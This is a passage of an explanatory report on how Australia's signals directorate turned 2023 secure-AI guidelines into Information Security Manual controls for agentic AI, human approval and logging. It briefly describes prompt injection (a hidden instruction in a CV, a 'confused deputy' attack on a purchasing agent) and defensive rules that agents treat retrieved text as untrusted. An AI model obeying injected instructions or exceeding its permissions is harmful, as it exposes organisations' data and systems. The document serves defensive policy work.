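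In its annual threat report in October, ASD called AI an "unprecedented" threat because foreign governments and criminals could use it to find weaknesses faster. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported that ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the past year, up 80%.

### Low-risk tasks and cyber defence

On 1 May 2026, ASD and its partners wrote that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On 27 May, ASD published its guidance on using AI in cyber defence, where the data is often sensitive and a mistake can shut down a network. The two do not directly conflict, because much of the AI in the second publication only analyses information and makes recommendations. But in the July notice, ASD described agentic AI in particular as a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

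The agencies urge caution because agents have the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including prompt injection, and can also take actions. Each added tool or data source gives attackers another way in. Standards are immature, and testing methods are unreliable. The agencies conclude that until these improve, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency.

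ASD's case for using AI in defence is mostly about speed. Attackers with AI can find and exploit a flaw before defenders working by hand notice it. In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it was shrinking, iTnews reported in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) notes that attackers may develop ways to exploit a flaw within hours, and asks boards to accept brief outages of online services more often so that staff can fix flaws quickly. Its immediate actions include naming one executive to answer for both attacks that use AI and the organisation's own use of it. ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a summit in September that organisations should embrace AI as a defensive tool and that Australia lacked a formal early warning system for AI threats,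 according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026).

ASD reconciles the two positions by limiting what the AI may do alone. An AI tool can sort alerts, look for flaws in code, connect the evidence after a break-in and draft a recovery plan. It may act without asking only if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and a person must approve any high-impact action. ASD also prefers AI inside purpose-built security software to a powerful model working on its own. ASD warns in *Using AI to strengthen cyber defence* that careless use can give attackers more to target.

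This works well enough for an AI tool that reads code and flags mistakes for a developer to fix. It works less well for some of ASD's other examples. In one, a team that tests an organisation's defences gives a model "relatively broad permissions" to study its systems, user accounts and known weaknesses. The model then works out how an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious attack. The findings are useful to the organisation, but they are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them too. In May the agencies had advised organisations never to give agentic AI broad access, especially to sensitive data. The model in the example may not count as an agent, but the theft of its findings would be just as harmful if it doesn't.

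Speed is also a problem. ASD suggests that AI could carry out several response plans at once, "at machine speed", with people overseeing the most important decisions. In a fast attack, those may be the decisions that cannot wait for someone's approval. For example, cutting a hospital's network off from the internet might stop an intruder, but it might also stop the hospital from operating. ASD would keep a person in charge of that choice, which seems right, but it gives up some of the speed that was the reason for using AI.

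The July notice made May's firm rule more of a starting point. ASD now advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's independence as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The May guidance had already recommended something similar, with deployment in phases and gradually increasing access. Neither publication sets a threshold for moving to the next phase, and an organisation would have to judge its agents by the same tests that the agencies consider unreliable. ASD's own published example is modest. ASD used some AI tools to compile the October threat report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat* (2026).

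## How much of the 2023 advice is now required in Australia?

Most of the 2023 advice now has some counterpart in the Information Security Manual (ISM), which ASD updates every three months. Australian Government entities have to use the manual, but they have considerable freedom to decide which of its measures suit a particular system. Private developers have to follow it only if a contract or law requires them to.

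### How ASD's advice becomes a rule for government

The obligation comes from the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which the Department of Home Affairs issues each year. The department's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026) says the framework prescribes what Australian Government entities "must do" to protect their people, information and resources. The department's *PSPF on a page 2026* (2026) adds that certain standards and technical manuals "set out additional mandatory requirements" for specific areas. The law firm Mallesons names the Information Security Manual (ISM) as one of those manuals in *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*.

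ASD describes its manual less strictly. It calls each numbered measure, such as ISM-2084, a control, and its notes on new editions list every new control as a recommendation. ASD expects organisations to be able to show that they adhere to the manual's principles, which are broad statements about good security, but asks them only to "consider" the detailed guidelines that contain the controls. The two descriptions are compatible if an entity must work through the ISM for each of its systems but need not adopt every control.

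For the public enquiry chatbot described earlier, the agency would work out how much harm an attack could do. It would then select controls, tailor them to the chatbot, put them in place and have an assessor check them. The agency's chief information security officer, or a delegate, approves the selection and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That officer can refuse permission, or allow the chatbot to run with fewer functions or only until a set date. For TOP SECRET systems, ASD's director-general makes the decision.

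This freedom matters because the agency cannot carry out some controls. ISM-2087, for example, covers verifying the source and integrity of a model's training data, which an agency that rents the model through an API never sees. The agency can ask the supplier for evidence, record what it could not verify, and leave the officer to accept the risk or choose another supplier. It can therefore launch a chatbot without a control that appears in a mandatory manual, and may not have broken any rule.

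The framework applies to Australian Government entities. The published compliance figures cover what the security company Cyble calls non-corporate Commonwealth entities, meaning departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, such as the Department of Veterans' Affairs.

### The AI controls, edition by edition

ASD added its first two AI controls seven months after the 2023 guidelines came out (*June 2024 Changes*, 2024). ISM-1923 recommended that developers of language model applications address the ten main risks listed by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security group. ISM-1924 recommended checking the "perplexity" of users' prompts, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. Some attacks rely on strings of near-gibberish, which have high perplexity. A hidden instruction in ordinary English, like the one in David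 C's CV example, would probably pass this check.

In September 2025 ASD widened ISM-1924 to cover all generative AI and dropped the reference to perplexity. ASD's *September 2025 changes* (2025) also introduced ISM-2072, which recommends storing models in a file format that cannot run code. This directly addresses the risk of malicious commands inside model files.

The largest expansion came three months later. ASD's *December 2025 changes* (2025) lists 12 new AI controls and the withdrawal of ISM-1923. One of the 12, ISM-2074, recommends that organisations have a policy on using general-purpose AI. The other 11, ISM-2084 to ISM-2094, are for developers of AI applications. They cover documentation, the integrity of models and training data, monitoring, limits on use, permissions and output filtering.

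ASD's *March 2026 changes* (2026) introduced a principle, GOV-08, that makes an organisation's board or executive committee accountable for ensuring that AI is "secure, controllable, human-supervised" and used ethically. Entities have less room to set aside a principle than a control. ASD also added ISM-2103, under which organisations should not train models on data from AI applications without the data owner's informed and explicit consent. Under ISM-2095, staff who use their own devices for OFFICIAL: Sensitive or PROTECTED work must not give unapproved AI agents access.

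The June 2026 edition was partly about using AI for defence, which the 2023 guidelines did not cover. In IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, Ghaith Kayed describes three controls that recommend "suitable" AI models for detecting attacks, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security) and software testing. He points out that ASD has not explained what makes a model suitable. ASD also extended its software development advice to AI that writes code, and a new control, ISM-2121, rules out developers who lack the security skills for a task. By ASD's definition, a developer may now be an AI, and Kayed asks how anyone would assess its competence. iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills* treated the control as a vetting rule for human coders.

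ASD's *September 2026 changes* (2026) concentrates on AI agents. It recommends giving every agent its own identity and keeping a register of each agent's owner, purpose, accounts, tools and access to data. It also tightens ISM-2113, which had recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for a person to approve. AI applications should now be unable to carry out sensitive or high-impact actions until a person has approved them.

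ISM-2157, another control from September, limits an agent to what both its user and its current task allow. If a payroll manager asks an agent to book a meeting room, the agent should not be able to read salaries, even though she can. This would reduce the damage in the "confused deputy" scenario from ASD's May guidance, in which an attacker inherited a purchasing agent's wide access.

The section on AI applications in ASD's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), a chapter of the ISM, now has 19 controls. In the March 2025 edition, it had two.

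### How closely do they match the 2023 recommendations?

The table below lists some of the main recommendations alongside the closest controls. Several of the controls apply to software in general, including AI applications.

| 2023 recommendation | ISM controls | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Model the threats to the system | ISM-1238, ISM-2039 | Close, though written for all software |
| Treat imported model weights as untrusted code | ISM-2072, ISM-2086 | Close |
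| Limit what an AI component can do | ISM-2092, ISM-2113, ISM-2156 | Close, and more detailed for agents |
| Document models, data and prompts | ISM-2084 | Partial: covers a model's characteristics, uses and risks, but does not mention prompts |
| Know where training data came from | ISM-2087, ISM-2088 | Close, and adds checks on the data's accuracy |
| Share hashes of model files and datasets | ISM-1797, ISM-2086 | Partial: developers supply checksums for installers and updates, and model users verify integrity |
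| Guard against copying through queries | ISM-2085, ISM-2090 | Close |
| Release only after a security evaluation | ISM-0402, ISM-2118 | Partial: no specific test of the model's behaviour |
| Give customers good audit logs at no extra charge | ISM-2042, ISM-2051 | Close |
| Watch for changes in the system's behaviour | ISM-2089 | Close |
| Log inputs, as far as privacy law allows | ISM-1911, ISM-2159 | Partial: covers security-relevant use and agents' actions, but does not mention prompts |
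| Let researchers look for flaws and report them | ISM-1616, ISM-1755 | Close |

The control on audit logs is easy to miss because it isn't in the AI section. ISM-2042 recommends that developers include and enable all built-in security measures in the basic product at no extra cost, and ASD's introduction to that control lists event logging among these measures. ISM-2051 adds that the logs should be good enough to help detect attacks.

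The match is weaker on evaluation before release. ISM-0402 recommends testing software for vulnerabilities before every release by analysing the code, probing the program as it runs, and checking its components for known flaws. These methods could find a weak login page, but none involves trying to talk a chatbot into misbehaving. ISM-2118 recommends vulnerability assessments and penetration tests before a system is deployed or significantly changed, and at least every six months afterwards. A good tester might include prompt injection in that work, but the ISM's AI section has no control for red teaming a model, the example of evaluation the agencies gave in 2023.

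The software chapter also has no control for several of the less technical recommendations. In that chapter, ASD does not ask developers to consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, weigh a model's complexity as a security matter, let customers preview a new version of a model, or tell users plainly what the system does badly. The documentation under ISM-2084 would help users learn about these weaknesses if the developer handed it over, but the control covers only writing it. The enquiry agency would probably miss preview access the most, because it rents its model.

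The ISM now addresses prompt injection much better than the 2023 text does. ISM-2158 recommends that agents treat anything they retrieve from outside as untrusted, even after software has checked and cleaned it. Retrieved text should never be able to change an agent's instructions, its permissions or the need for human approval. ASD says in its commentary that filtering cannot eliminate the problem, which agrees with David C's warning about filters.

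Developers may find two measures hard to reconcile. The 2023 guidelines advised providers to log inputs so that they could investigate misuse. ISM-2123, from June 2026, recommends securely deleting all of a chat session's prompts and outputs when someone removes the session from the application. ASD's *Guidelines for security assurance* (2026) recommends keeping event logs in searchable form for at least 12 months. An agency whose event logs contain users' prompts cannot fully satisfy both. It could log only that it received a suspicious prompt, and lose the wording, or it could keep the wording and explain to its authorising officer why it hasn't deleted everything. The 2023 guidelines left this privacy question open, and it remains unresolved, though agencies now have firmer advice on both logging and deletion.

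### Did co-sealing cause these controls?

The later AI controls in ASD's manual cover many of the same subjects as the guidelines, which Australia endorsed in 2023. ASD listed the guidelines as further reading in the software chapter by March 2025, when the chapter had only two AI controls, and still lists them, so the people who wrote the later controls knew about them. This suggests, but does not prove, that Australia wrote the guidelines into its manual.

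The evidence for OWASP's influence is stronger. ASD named the OWASP list in its first AI control, and the notes for June 2024 and December 2025 do not mention the 2023 guidelines. In its December 2025 edition, ASD withdrew that control and added new ones under headings such as "Unbounded consumption" and "Excessive agency", which are OWASP's names for risks on its list. ASD appears to have replaced a reference to the whole list with its own measures against individual risks. OWASP had published versions of the list in May and October 2023, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, so ASD could have drawn on it without the guidelines.

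The control on free security features, ISM-2042, may have yet another origin. ASD's further reading on secure defaults includes the American-led advice on secure by design software, which Australia joined in April 2023, before the AI guidelines. ISM-2042 first appeared in the June 2025 edition of the manual. ASD's *June 2025 changes* (2025) explains that the manual's governing principles were rewritten in that edition to support secure by design and secure by default practices in general.

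Co-sealing may still have helped, for example by making it easier for ASD staff to argue for AI controls. But most of the controls came two years or more after the guidelines, and much of their structure came from other sources, so ASD would probably have written similar controls without co-sealing the British document.

### Do government entities comply?

Compliance figures for the PSPF as a whole show very little about AI. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reported that 92% of entities achieved an overall rating of effective compliance in 2024–25. For technology security, which includes cyber security and the AI controls, the figure was 79%.

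That reporting year ended before ASD published the 12 controls of December 2025. Even a later figure of the same kind would be hard to interpret, because an entity can leave out a control for good reasons and still comply. A useful survey would cover how many entities run AI systems, which AI controls they selected for each system, and whether an independent assessor found those controls working.

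Assessors may add some pressure to produce such evidence. The security firm Cybernion tells customers that assessors registered under an ASD program will now test against the new controls when a system has an AI feature and data marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. Cybernion has a commercial interest in saying so, but an assessor could hardly ignore controls that an entity has selected.

Home Affairs has been more concerned with ordinary security. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department told entities in a PSPF advisory they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. It pointed them instead to the ISM and the Essential Eight, ASD's list of basic protective measures. None of the AI controls in the software chapter counts towards the Essential Eight. The 2026 edition of the PSPF does address AI directly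 in one respect, by adding training on AI use.

### What about private developers?

ASD marks its AI controls as suitable for non-government systems too, but the manual alone does not oblige private companies to use them. The controls would most obviously become binding through contracts. Mallesons explains that a government supplier must implement PSPF controls where a contract, deed or direction requires it, and that some government tenders now set the relevant PSPF or ISM measures as a minimum standard. A start-up that sells a chatbot to a department may therefore have to meet controls that a competitor selling only to shops can ignore. Agreeing to those controls would not commit the start-up to following the 2023 guidelines, since ASD cites them only as further reading in the manual's software chapter.

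Some laws may have an indirect effect. ASD advises organisations to check legislation such as the Privacy Act 1988 and the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, but does not try to cover every legal requirement. Techpartner.news reported in *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* that new federal rules are meant partly to prepare critical infrastructure operators for risks from AI. The rules also deal with major suppliers under foreign ownership, control or influence. As a result, a developer that sells AI to a power company may face harder questions from that customer.

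Voluntary standards cannot fill the gap, because companies would be free to disregard the 17 recommendations even if a standard cited them all. The Australian Government's technical standard covers AI from design through to use, but it offers practical guidance to government agencies, not private developers.

### The British route

The UK has done more to turn similar advice into something private developers can adopt. In January 2025 it published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. From the start, the government meant the code to help create a global standard with baseline security requirements at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and the code fed into the European standard ETSI EN 304 223. Sotiropoulos's guide to implementing the code lists the 2023 guidelines among its references, but this doesn't show how much the guidelines shaped the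 code.

Neither the British code nor the ETSI standard binds Australian companies. However, a buyer can name the ETSI standard in a tender and ask suppliers to show how their products meet each requirement. The 2023 guidelines were never precise enough for that. Australia's approach is probably stronger for government systems, because federal agencies have to work through the ISM and justify what they leave out. An Australian business buying a chatbot for its customers may get more practical use from the ETSI standard than from anything ASD co-sealed in 2023.
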